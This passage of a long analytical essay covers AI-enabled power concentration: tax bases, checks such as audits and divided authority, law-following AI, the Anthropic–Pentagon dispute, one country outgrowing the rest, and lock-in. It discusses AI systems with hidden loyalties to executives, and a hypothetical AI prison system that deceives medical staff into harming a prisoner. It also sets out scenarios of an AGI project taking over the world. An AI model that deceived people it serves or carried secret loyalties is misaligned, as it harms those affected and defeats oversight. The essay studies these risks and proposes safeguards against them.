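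Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work and few serve in armies, yet governments treat them with great care because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that voting rights can protect people the economy doesn't need, at least while the rest of the political system keeps working. It doesn't show that those rights would survive if nearly everyone were in the same position.

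In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose redesigning the constitution to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and companies, with checks and balances among all four. This may suit a gradual loss of human influence, in which AI systems shape decisions that no particular person controls. It is poorly suited to dealing with a coup, because an AI workforce loyal to a president is an extension of the president, and calling it a separate actor could help him avoid blame.

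### What governments would tax, and whom they would heed

Most governments depend on taxing wages. In 2024 the US federal government got about 84% of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and about 11% from taxes on company profits. Some of the taxed personal income came from investments, but most was pay. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of American output for over a century.

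Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%, and wages then fall from 60% of output to 10%.

| | Wages are 60% of output | Wages are 10% of output | Wages are 10% and output has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Share that comes from wages | 75% | 18% | 18% |

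Without growth, the government would lose almost a third of its revenue, though it could make up the loss by raising the tax on capital to about 23%. With growth, it would have more money than before at the old tax rates. In both cases, most of the money would come from the owners of capital, who may be few and able to move their assets abroad. A government that needed their cooperation would have to listen to them, while a strike by workers would reduce its revenue very little.

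Economists have mostly studied how to replace the revenue from taxing wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest taxing consumption more as wages disappear, and later taxing AI systems directly if they come to use much of what the economy produces. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that taxing robots makes sense only until the workers displaced by robots have retired, but their model assumes that younger people can train for other jobs. Taxing capital also requires cooperation among countries. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions.

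Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that owners of capital, skilled workers and labourers have always needed one another. He worries that if robots and AI end that dependence, workers will lose bargaining power that new taxes would not restore. The rich would then have reason to undo public education and no reason to pay for a basic income. He also expects the leading AI companies to absorb much of the economy and merge with the security state, and he considers competition policy a critical remedy. He describes these outcomes together as a tail risk, meaning they are unlikely but would be disastrous. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whom Carvalho quotes, expected in 2023 that AI would "further lower wages for many people" without causing mass joblessness. Most people would keep some bargaining power under that forecast, but it assumed that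 AI would remain fairly limited.

Countries whose governments get most of their revenue from oil give some idea of what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many are autocracies whose rulers buy loyalty with oil money. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This evidence supports a narrower fear than Carvalho's. Revenue from AI would probably help an autocrat stay in power, but it need not destroy a democracy that is already strong.

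Governments could share the proceeds with everyone, but then citizens would depend on the state for their income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this reverses the old relationship, in which the state depended on citizens for its revenue. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Payments that a constitution guarantees, or shares that citizens own outright, would be harder to take away.

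### Testing the checks

**Independent audits** are the main defence against hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends giving outside auditors access to a model's inner workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Auditors with weaker AI than the developer might still miss something, and if a country had only one leading project, nobody outside it would have the expertise to check. Governments may also be poorly equipped. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers told a court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Companies can also remove evidence before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, so a body such as a legislative committee would need to receive the full version of any audit for hidden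 loyalties.

**Buying robots from several suppliers** protects an army against a coup only if the loyal robots would resist the disloyal ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any one supplier's robots are secretly loyal to someone. If an army buys all its robots from one company, there is a 5% chance that the whole army is disloyal. If it buys equally from four unrelated companies, the chance that at least three quarters of the army is disloyal falls to about one in 2,000, but the chance that at least a quarter is disloyal rises to 19%. A quarter could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. The benefit also disappears if all four companies use the same AI system to design their robots.

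**Divided authority** addresses open loyalty. No single person should be able to command enough robots for a coup, or retrain them to obey someone new. Large operations could require approval from several officials, and changes to a model could require approval from separate teams. The rule has to bind senior executives and presidents too, because they are the most likely to demand an exception. It fails if one person appoints all the approvers, so for military and police systems, at least one approval should come from outside the executive, for instance from a court or a committee that includes the opposition.

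**Broad access** prevents a few people from using far better AI than anyone else, but it conflicts with keeping weapons from people who would misuse them. Forethought would make AI for strategy and analysis public wherever possible, give hacking tools first to those who defend important systems, and restrict weapons design to several government bodies that watch one another. The National Security Agency reportedly asked to confine cryptography research to a small team, which would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk from exclusive access. Letting the legislature's own experts see the results would reduce the second risk. Legislators would also need enough computing power, because the same model is far more useful to someone who can run a million copies of it.

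**Whistleblower protection** works only if there are people who can see wrongdoing and report it. If AI did all the work at a laboratory, an executive could give improper orders that no employee saw. One remedy is to keep people at several stages of the work. Another is to have AI systems report improper orders to an independent body. That body would need a way to handle false alarms, and a system secretly loyal to the executive would not report the orders.

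**Legislatures and courts** can punish abuses and change the rules, but they are slow. In March 2026 Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in a federal appeals court, which expedited the case but still took six and a half months to rule. If technology advanced ten times faster, more than five years of change at today's pace would happen during that wait. A legislature can act sooner, but a majority that owes its seats to the president may not want to. Letting a minority of members demand documents and inspections would help.

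Someone could also remove any of these checks. Forethought responds that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity arises, so even imperfect safeguards would prevent some attempts. That seems right about an executive who has never planned a coup, but it is less reassuring about a determined president with a loyal legislature. Against such a president, what the AI systems would refuse to do matters more.

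### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in sensitive jobs should take over the human official's duty to disobey illegal orders, and serve their employers only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their employer into trouble.

The law now restrains officials partly because they fear prison and lawsuits, which an AI does not. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a state prison. To punish a prisoner for insolence, it tricks the medical staff into withholding his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden, and the state would probably have paid. But the AI is not a "person" he can sue under the relevant statute, the staff acted in good faith, and in some states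 the government is immune, so he gets nothing.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an outside evaluation of the proposal, traces it to the old legal principle that people who act for someone else remain responsible for obeying the law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also concludes that an AI agent should be loyal to its user except where an action would be illegal. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) cautions that AI systems differ from soldiers, whom armies expect to refuse criminal orders because they can exercise moral judgment and answer for what they do. AI systems can follow rules for refusing, but they can't take responsibility in that way, and people disagree about what the rules should be.

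O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test AI agents before giving them sensitive work, much as governments refuse to hire felons as police. They accept that agents need not obey every law, since murder and violations of the constitution matter far more than jaywalking. They also leave open how certain an agent must be that an order is illegal before it refuses, which is hardest to settle when the order comes from the top of government.

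### A president's disputed order

Suppose AI systems do most of the work of a country's federal police. The president has declared an emergency, and the legislature will vote in three hours on whether to end it. Citing a bomb threat, the president orders the systems to keep legislators out of the building. His lawyers have written an opinion that emergency law allows this. The opposition calls the order a coup, and no court has ruled on it.

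If the systems simply obey the president, they won't show the hesitation that saved South Korea's assembly. Having them defer to the government's lawyers would change little, because the president chose those lawyers. The company that built the systems could instead train them to follow its own intentions, but then an unelected executive would control the police.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI interpreting the constitution for itself might reach a conclusion that no human lawyer shares and act on it across the whole country. A clever president could also search the text for loopholes. Having the AI predict how a court would rule is more attractive, because it ties the decision to an authority that people already accept. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance that the president will bribe a judge or pardon everyone involved. But many rules that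 bind a president never reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

Governments could appoint a committee to settle such disputes. Forethought points out that if all the machines obeyed the committee, the committee could stage a coup. Supreme courts couldn't do this today, because soldiers would ignore a court that declared itself the government. As an improvement, Forethought tentatively suggests having AI predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but admits this is hard to define.

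The case is easier if the systems don't have to decide who is right. If they wrongly refuse, human officers can still search the building for a bomb and the vote goes ahead with some extra risk, whereas wrongly obeying may disable the only body that could correct the mistake that night. A legislature could therefore write a narrow rule in advance that no AI system may use force to stop a legislature, court or electoral body from meeting, whatever the legal argument, and that any such order goes at once to the leaders of all the parties and the highest court. Forethought suggests a broader rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

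A rule like this works only if the country keeps enough human police to do what the machines won't. It also needs protection against retraining, or the president could spend the three hours replacing the systems with more obedient ones. The rule covers only dramatic orders, so a president who had AI investigate opponents one at a time, with some legal basis in each case, might never trigger it.

### What developers' rules provide

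Companies already decide much of this in their model specifications, which describe how their AI should behave and whom it should obey. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, subject to human oversight and firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

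Human control guards well against AI that escapes everyone's control, but it doesn't fully protect against a coup, because the president who orders one is human too. An AI system can refuse orders and still accept being shut down. A police system that refused to block the legislature and then let officials switch it off would have withheld its help from the coup without seizing any power itself.

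Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, notes that coups and other illegitimate seizures of power have needed the help of many people. It asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But the document covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Such a refusal would matter most in the models that governments use for military and intelligence work.

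### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government treated Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI model, Claude, as a danger. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that the terms allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

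On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy or sabotage, or use emergency production powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. After they refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

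Two courts then disagreed about it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. The company had no access to the Pentagon's systems, so it could neither enforce those limits technically nor see directly how Claude was used. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

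On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found Hegseth's decision reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority had already shown reluctance to overrule the Pentagon. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US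 Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The government had a point that a company able to veto military operations would itself hold dangerous power, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. But Anthropic had only a contract. If it believed the Pentagon was breaking the terms, it could complain or sue, and the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. Having several suppliers protects a country against hidden loyalties, but it also made it easier for the government to avoid the one supplier that set limits.

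Katsas's worry applies much more strongly to law-following AI, which would refuse some orders, possibly in the middle of an operation. If a government can exclude a supplier because its restrictions might get in the way, it could also exclude one whose machines refuse unlawful orders, which gives companies that want military contracts a reason not to build such machines. The demand for "all lawful uses" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. Day to day, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide.

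Congress could answer both sides' objections by writing the limits into law. A statute could specify which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons are forbidden, and require every supplier's military AI to refuse orders that plainly violate it. The limits would then no longer be a company imposing its own views on the armed forces, and a defence secretary could not escape them by changing suppliers.

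## How one country could outgrow the rest

Legislatures and courts can sometimes stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, but they do much less to protect foreigners. If one country's economy became a hundred times larger than all the others combined, every other country would depend on its goodwill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain such an advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

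### How a lead grows

When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. If American output is eight times Britain's and both grow by 3% a year, it will still be eight times Britain's in a hundred years.

Under superexponential growth, a larger economy's relative lead over a smaller one widens. A simple model is dY/dt = aY^(1+e), where Y is a country's output, t is time, and a and e are positive constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, aY^e, which rises with Y because a larger economy can afford more machines and AI researchers.

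Suppose a and e both equal 1 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. A country that starts at Y₀ has an output of Y₀ / (1 − Y₀t) at time t.

| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

At time 0.5 the formula makes the larger economy infinite. Real growth must stop short of that, and the smaller country could then begin to catch up. The model cannot be used to predict how large the ratio between the two economies would be by then.

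Both countries follow the same growth curve, with the smaller one further back, so a lead can also be measured in time. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth accelerates, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. In general, a lead of L years makes the leader's economy 2^(L/D) times as large, where D is the time output takes to double. Davidson thinks D could eventually fall to weeks.

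### Trade, allies and suppliers

The model treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade, and a group of countries that trade freely grows more like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country got the same AI at once and the others traded among themselves, their combined economy, with 75% of world output, would outgrow America's. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

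Gains from ordinary AI would not take the United States that far. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is about whether AI could divide the world as the Industrial Revolution did. It collects estimates that AI will add between about 1% and 45% to output, mostly over ten years. Even if American output rose by 45% and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would reach only 33%. The estimates assume that AI will only partly replace human labour, and the paper does not cover AGI.

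Davidson expects a much larger shift from AGI. He calculates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 70% of world output. The same rise would take China from 20% to two thirds. The British precedent is weaker than the eightfold figure suggests, because Britain started with a tiny share and produced only around a tenth of world output at its peak. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could hold a majority without such a rise.

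But a bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them cut off the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later cut off the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to take the first step. He doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway. The single-country case depends on the government staying stronger than the companies and people who own most of the machines.

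Dependence on foreign suppliers is a more practical obstacle. No country can make advanced computer chips alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the best chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months, and if it doubled every month, in about seven weeks. The country could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or reduce its dependence gradually.

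The losses might not be equal, though. If the United States had 60% of world output and lost three quarters of it while other countries lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 43%. A supplier like ASML could also demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with a rival instead.

### Can the others copy fast enough?

Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of technology through trade, copying or theft, the most convincing objection. Rivals can copy what the leader had to discover for itself, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it reasoned for longer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

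Governments have struggled before to stop technology from spreading abroad. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting their machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the designs and sailed to America, where he soon had similar machines running in Rhode Island. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and engineering skills throughout its economy, rather than by monopolising any invention. If he is right, even a country that kept its discoveries secret could fall behind one that used technology more widely.

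Companies in the leading country would also resist secrecy. A company that sells robots abroad keeps the whole price, while its country loses some of its lead because the sale helps rivals learn. To outgrow the world, a government would have to block many profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a time. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He considers it more likely if a small group had already seized power at home, or if a bloc of democracies extended today's limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian rivals. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop copying, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

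Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks a much smaller effort would be enough. He argues that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so rivals could not use them to keep up with a country whose AI made progress a hundred times as fast. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. A rival might spend a year copying a robot only to find it obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because hardly any people would still know the secrets.

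In the formula 2^(L/D), Kokotajlo expects the doubling time D to shrink while the copying time L stays about the same. If both shrank tenfold, the leader's relative size would not change. Davidson replies that other countries will have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because someone copying a product has more clues than its inventor did. This argument holds only if the copier's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, and Davidson concedes that six months could be too large a gap in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But software cannot improve at that rate forever. Once it slows, rivals would get AI of similar quality, and they could still catch up if factories and robots needed many more years to multiply.

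A small head start is most dangerous if an industrial explosion follows the intelligence explosion within months. A slower start to the industrial explosion seems more likely, and would give other countries more time to copy the leader.

### The gap between American and Chinese AI

China's effort to match American AI is the best current evidence of how fast such copying happens. Epoch AI finds that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. China stayed this close with far less private investment in AI, $12.4 billion compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

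By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which (Fortune, 2026). A lead of that size means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the lead was over 300 points, which corresponds to about 85%.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and observers disagreed about whether China had caught up. The model beat the best American models at one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and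 American government testers, found K3 significantly weaker at hacking tasks than the latest leading models. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall. He added that the gap was shorter than before but "the months are denser now", which is Davidson's point about a lead measured in time.

The gap then widened on at least one measure. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the American lead on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month. The best American model gained seven points and the best Chinese model gained one. The gap on the index was only four points in January, but its tests have since changed, so that figure may not be comparable with the later ones. In October, by contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily,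 put the gap at a record low of around 3%.

Efforts to stop copying probably explain some of the recent widening of the gap between American and Chinese models. Chinese developers had been training their models on answers from stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it, which has helped to delay the next large model from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 19 November a new American rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. But American models were also improving unusually fast in the same weeks, and nobody has separated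 the effect of that progress from the effect of the restrictions.

These events fit Davidson's view that technology spreads quickly by default but that a leader can slow the spread by trying. They also make it harder to estimate how far behind China would be without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China could achieve with its own chips, data and researchers from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. The more China depends on what it gets from the United States, the further a well-guarded leader could pull ahead.

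Whether a seven-month lead matters depends on how fast the economy is growing. The following figures are for a hypothetical country whose whole economy, not just its AI models, is seven months ahead of an otherwise identical rival's.

| Time for output to double | Leader's size relative to its rival | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 1.02 times | 50.4% |
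| 1 year | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 3 months | 5 times | 83% |
| 1 month | 128 times | 99% |

At today's growth rate, the lead gives almost no advantage, and even if economies doubled every year, the rival would still have 40%. The United States may not lead in the whole economy either. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which could matter more than better software once growth depends on making machines.

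### Claiming what nobody owns

A country that outgrew the rest by inventing things sooner might lose its lead when invention slowed down. Davidson argues that it could keep the lead by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and people use the equivalent of only about 0.01% of that. A country that produced 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's usable energy and materials. Its rivals could later learn to build equally good machines, but they would have little energy and few materials left for them.

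A country might also claim more than its share of output. Suppose two space industries start at the same size, one two years before the other, and each doubles every year until they have used up everything within reach. The earlier one will always be four times as large, so it will end up with 80%. Other countries might see this coming and threaten to stop it, and Davidson leaves open whether the leader could win them over by promising to respect their sovereignty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes similar races on Earth, in which an early leader builds huge solar farms on the high seas, buys up rare minerals or files patents on an unprecedented scale.

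The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but American law has let companies own what they extract there since 2015, and no treaty limits how much they may take. A claim is also worth little unless its holder can defend it. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly discovered lands outside Europe. The division failed because France, England and the Netherlands soon had ships as good as Spain's, and they later settled or seized large parts of those lands. A country leading in space would have to occupy the best places, and be able to keep others out, before its rivals had comparable spacecraft.

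### Why a country might attack before it falls behind

Other countries may attack the leader before it outgrows them. War destroys things both sides value, so two governments should in principle always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they may still fail, even if neither misjudges the other's strength. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger, so its rival may attack before then.

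Under the general condition Robert Powell stated in 2006, peace breaks down if the amount the rising state could win by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than an immediate war would destroy.

Suppose two countries are dividing benefits worth 100 in total. The first year's benefits are worth 4, and each later year's are worth 4% less than the previous year's. A war would destroy a fifth of whatever remained, and the winner would take the rest. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning now, so it can expect 56 from a war now, and its rival can expect 24. In a year, the declining country's chance of winning will have fallen to 30%.

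To keep the peace, the rising country could give its rival all of the first year's benefits, worth 4. After that, it could win 56% of the remaining benefits by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise its rival more than the other 44%, worth about 42. The declining country can count on at most 46 from peace and expects 56 from war, so it attacks. In Powell's terms, the rising country's expected payoff from war will soon grow by about 30, while a war now would destroy only 20.

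If the same shift in power took ten years, the rising country could first hand over ten years of benefits. That would let it credibly offer about 63 in total, and the declining country would be better off accepting. Explosive growth is dangerous in this respect because it could compress a ten-year shift into one year.

If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was a year away from AI that could disable their nuclear missiles, they would have reason to steal the AI, sabotage the data centres or bomb them, whatever American leaders promised. American leaders would face the same temptation if China's robot factories were about to outproduce the rest of the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this danger Thucydides' Trap, after the historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

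Growth also gives countries more to lose by fighting. A country with 40% of today's world output would be more than twice as rich with 10% of an economy ten times as large, so it would have reason to accept the smaller share if it expected to keep it. A rising state also has reason to hold back if it expects an attack, but its restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it. With AI, the rival might have to guess, because the research happens inside a few buildings.

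A rival's growing power can push a country toward war, but it does not always do so. In 1914, some German generals wanted war before Russia finished rearming. However, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war between them, and it did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons currently limit how much power a country gains from having a larger economy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with so large an economic lead would probably gain the technology to destroy or block those weapons. That may be true, but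 it makes the approach to dominance more dangerous, because a nuclear state that expected to lose its deterrent would have a very strong reason to act while it still had one.

### Could the first AGI project govern the world?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. It assumes that the project can make its AI obey whomever it chooses, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else had far weaker AI. It might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from building their own superintelligence. The project alone would decide whether to give power back, for example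 by publishing its models.

Each step could fail. The AI might not obey the board, and bottlenecks might slow the intelligence explosion enough for rivals to catch up. Chinese models have stayed within about a year of American ones, and American companies are even closer to one another. Three American companies hold the top ten places in Huxiu's ranking. A single project could pull far ahead only if progress became so fast that a lead of a few months was decisive, or if a government merged the leading companies.

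Slower progress would also give other governments time to react. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Davidson estimates that a company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and nine months before others matched its AI, would have to double those assets every month to exceed the $400 trillion owned by everyone else (2⁹ is 512). He would bet against that because he expects the first doubling after AGI to take about a year, though he later came to think it somewhat more plausible.

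A national project would be harder to stop. Other countries could still threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until it gave them access to its AI. These threats would work less well against a project that several governments ran together. Such a group would have more military power, could include every important chip supplier, and would leave fewer strong countries outside to oppose it. Forethought still prefers a joint project because one person would be less likely to gain control of it.

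The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States also had the world's largest economy, yet it did not become a world government. It had few bombs at first, its public wanted soldiers home, and Soviet spies helped Moscow build its own bomb sooner. A superintelligent AI could help a leading country invent better weapons and keep its secrets, which nuclear bombs could not do for the Americans. The example is therefore better evidence that a leading country may choose not to dominate than that it would be unable to.

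Forethought recommends that the project offer countries outside it large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, so that they don't steal the AI or attack. Those countries might not believe assurances alone, for the reasons Fearon and Powell give. The project would do better to hand over something it could not easily take back, such as copies of its models or control of essential chip factories, while the others were still strong enough to refuse a bad deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could also build their automated armies to obey a treaty and let each other verify that they had done so. That would solve the commitment problem directly, but only if the verification technology arrived while each side still needed the other's consent.

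## What lock-in means and whether it is possible

If two countries built armies of machines to obey a treaty, the machines might still be enforcing it long after everyone who signed it had died. No treaty has lasted like that, because people die, change their minds and lose wars. Some researchers think AI could remove most of these causes of change, so that an arrangement made this century could last for millions of years.

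In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares civilisation to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique published on Crooked Timber, calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is still easy to shape, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity. Judging such claims first requires defining what it would mean for a society to become locked in.

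### Definitions

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) treats lock-in as a loss of options, in which key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He is mainly concerned with bad outcomes: extinction, collapse without recovery, and permanent dystopia. According to *What is lock-in?*, a survey from Formation Research, Ord's dystopias include worlds enforced by a small group, worlds that people dislike but cannot coordinate to change, and worlds that people mistakenly want.

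*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) instead defines lock-in in terms of probabilities. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and far fewer outcomes have a realistic chance afterwards. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Suppose such an observer gives each of five religions a 20% chance of being dominant in a million years. An event that raises one religion's chance to 96% and lowers the others to 1% each has locked that religion in, even if everyone remains free to convert.

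They avoid Ord's wording because calling a change impossible means it is impossible for someone, and it is often hard to say whose options count. For example, a government might build AI officials that can rewrite the constitution but will never want to. Philosophers similarly disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define it by lost potential or lost expected value, and which probabilities to use.

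MacAskill considers Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in the best available, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers a different term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the cases that matter most to him, the people in power could leave and never choose to. Defining lock-in as a persistent state would also exclude a society that might settle into endless cycles of boom and bust. There is also no sharp line between a large fall in uncertainty and a small one. He therefore treats lock-in as a strong form of path dependence, the lasting effect of an event that could easily have gone otherwise. To count as "persistent path-dependence", the effect must be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change how good the future is.

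Lock-in differs from stability. Formation Research defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying the same for a long time, so the pyramids of Giza count as an example. Under the probability definition, the outcome must have been uncertain beforehand, and the world may keep changing afterwards within a narrow range.

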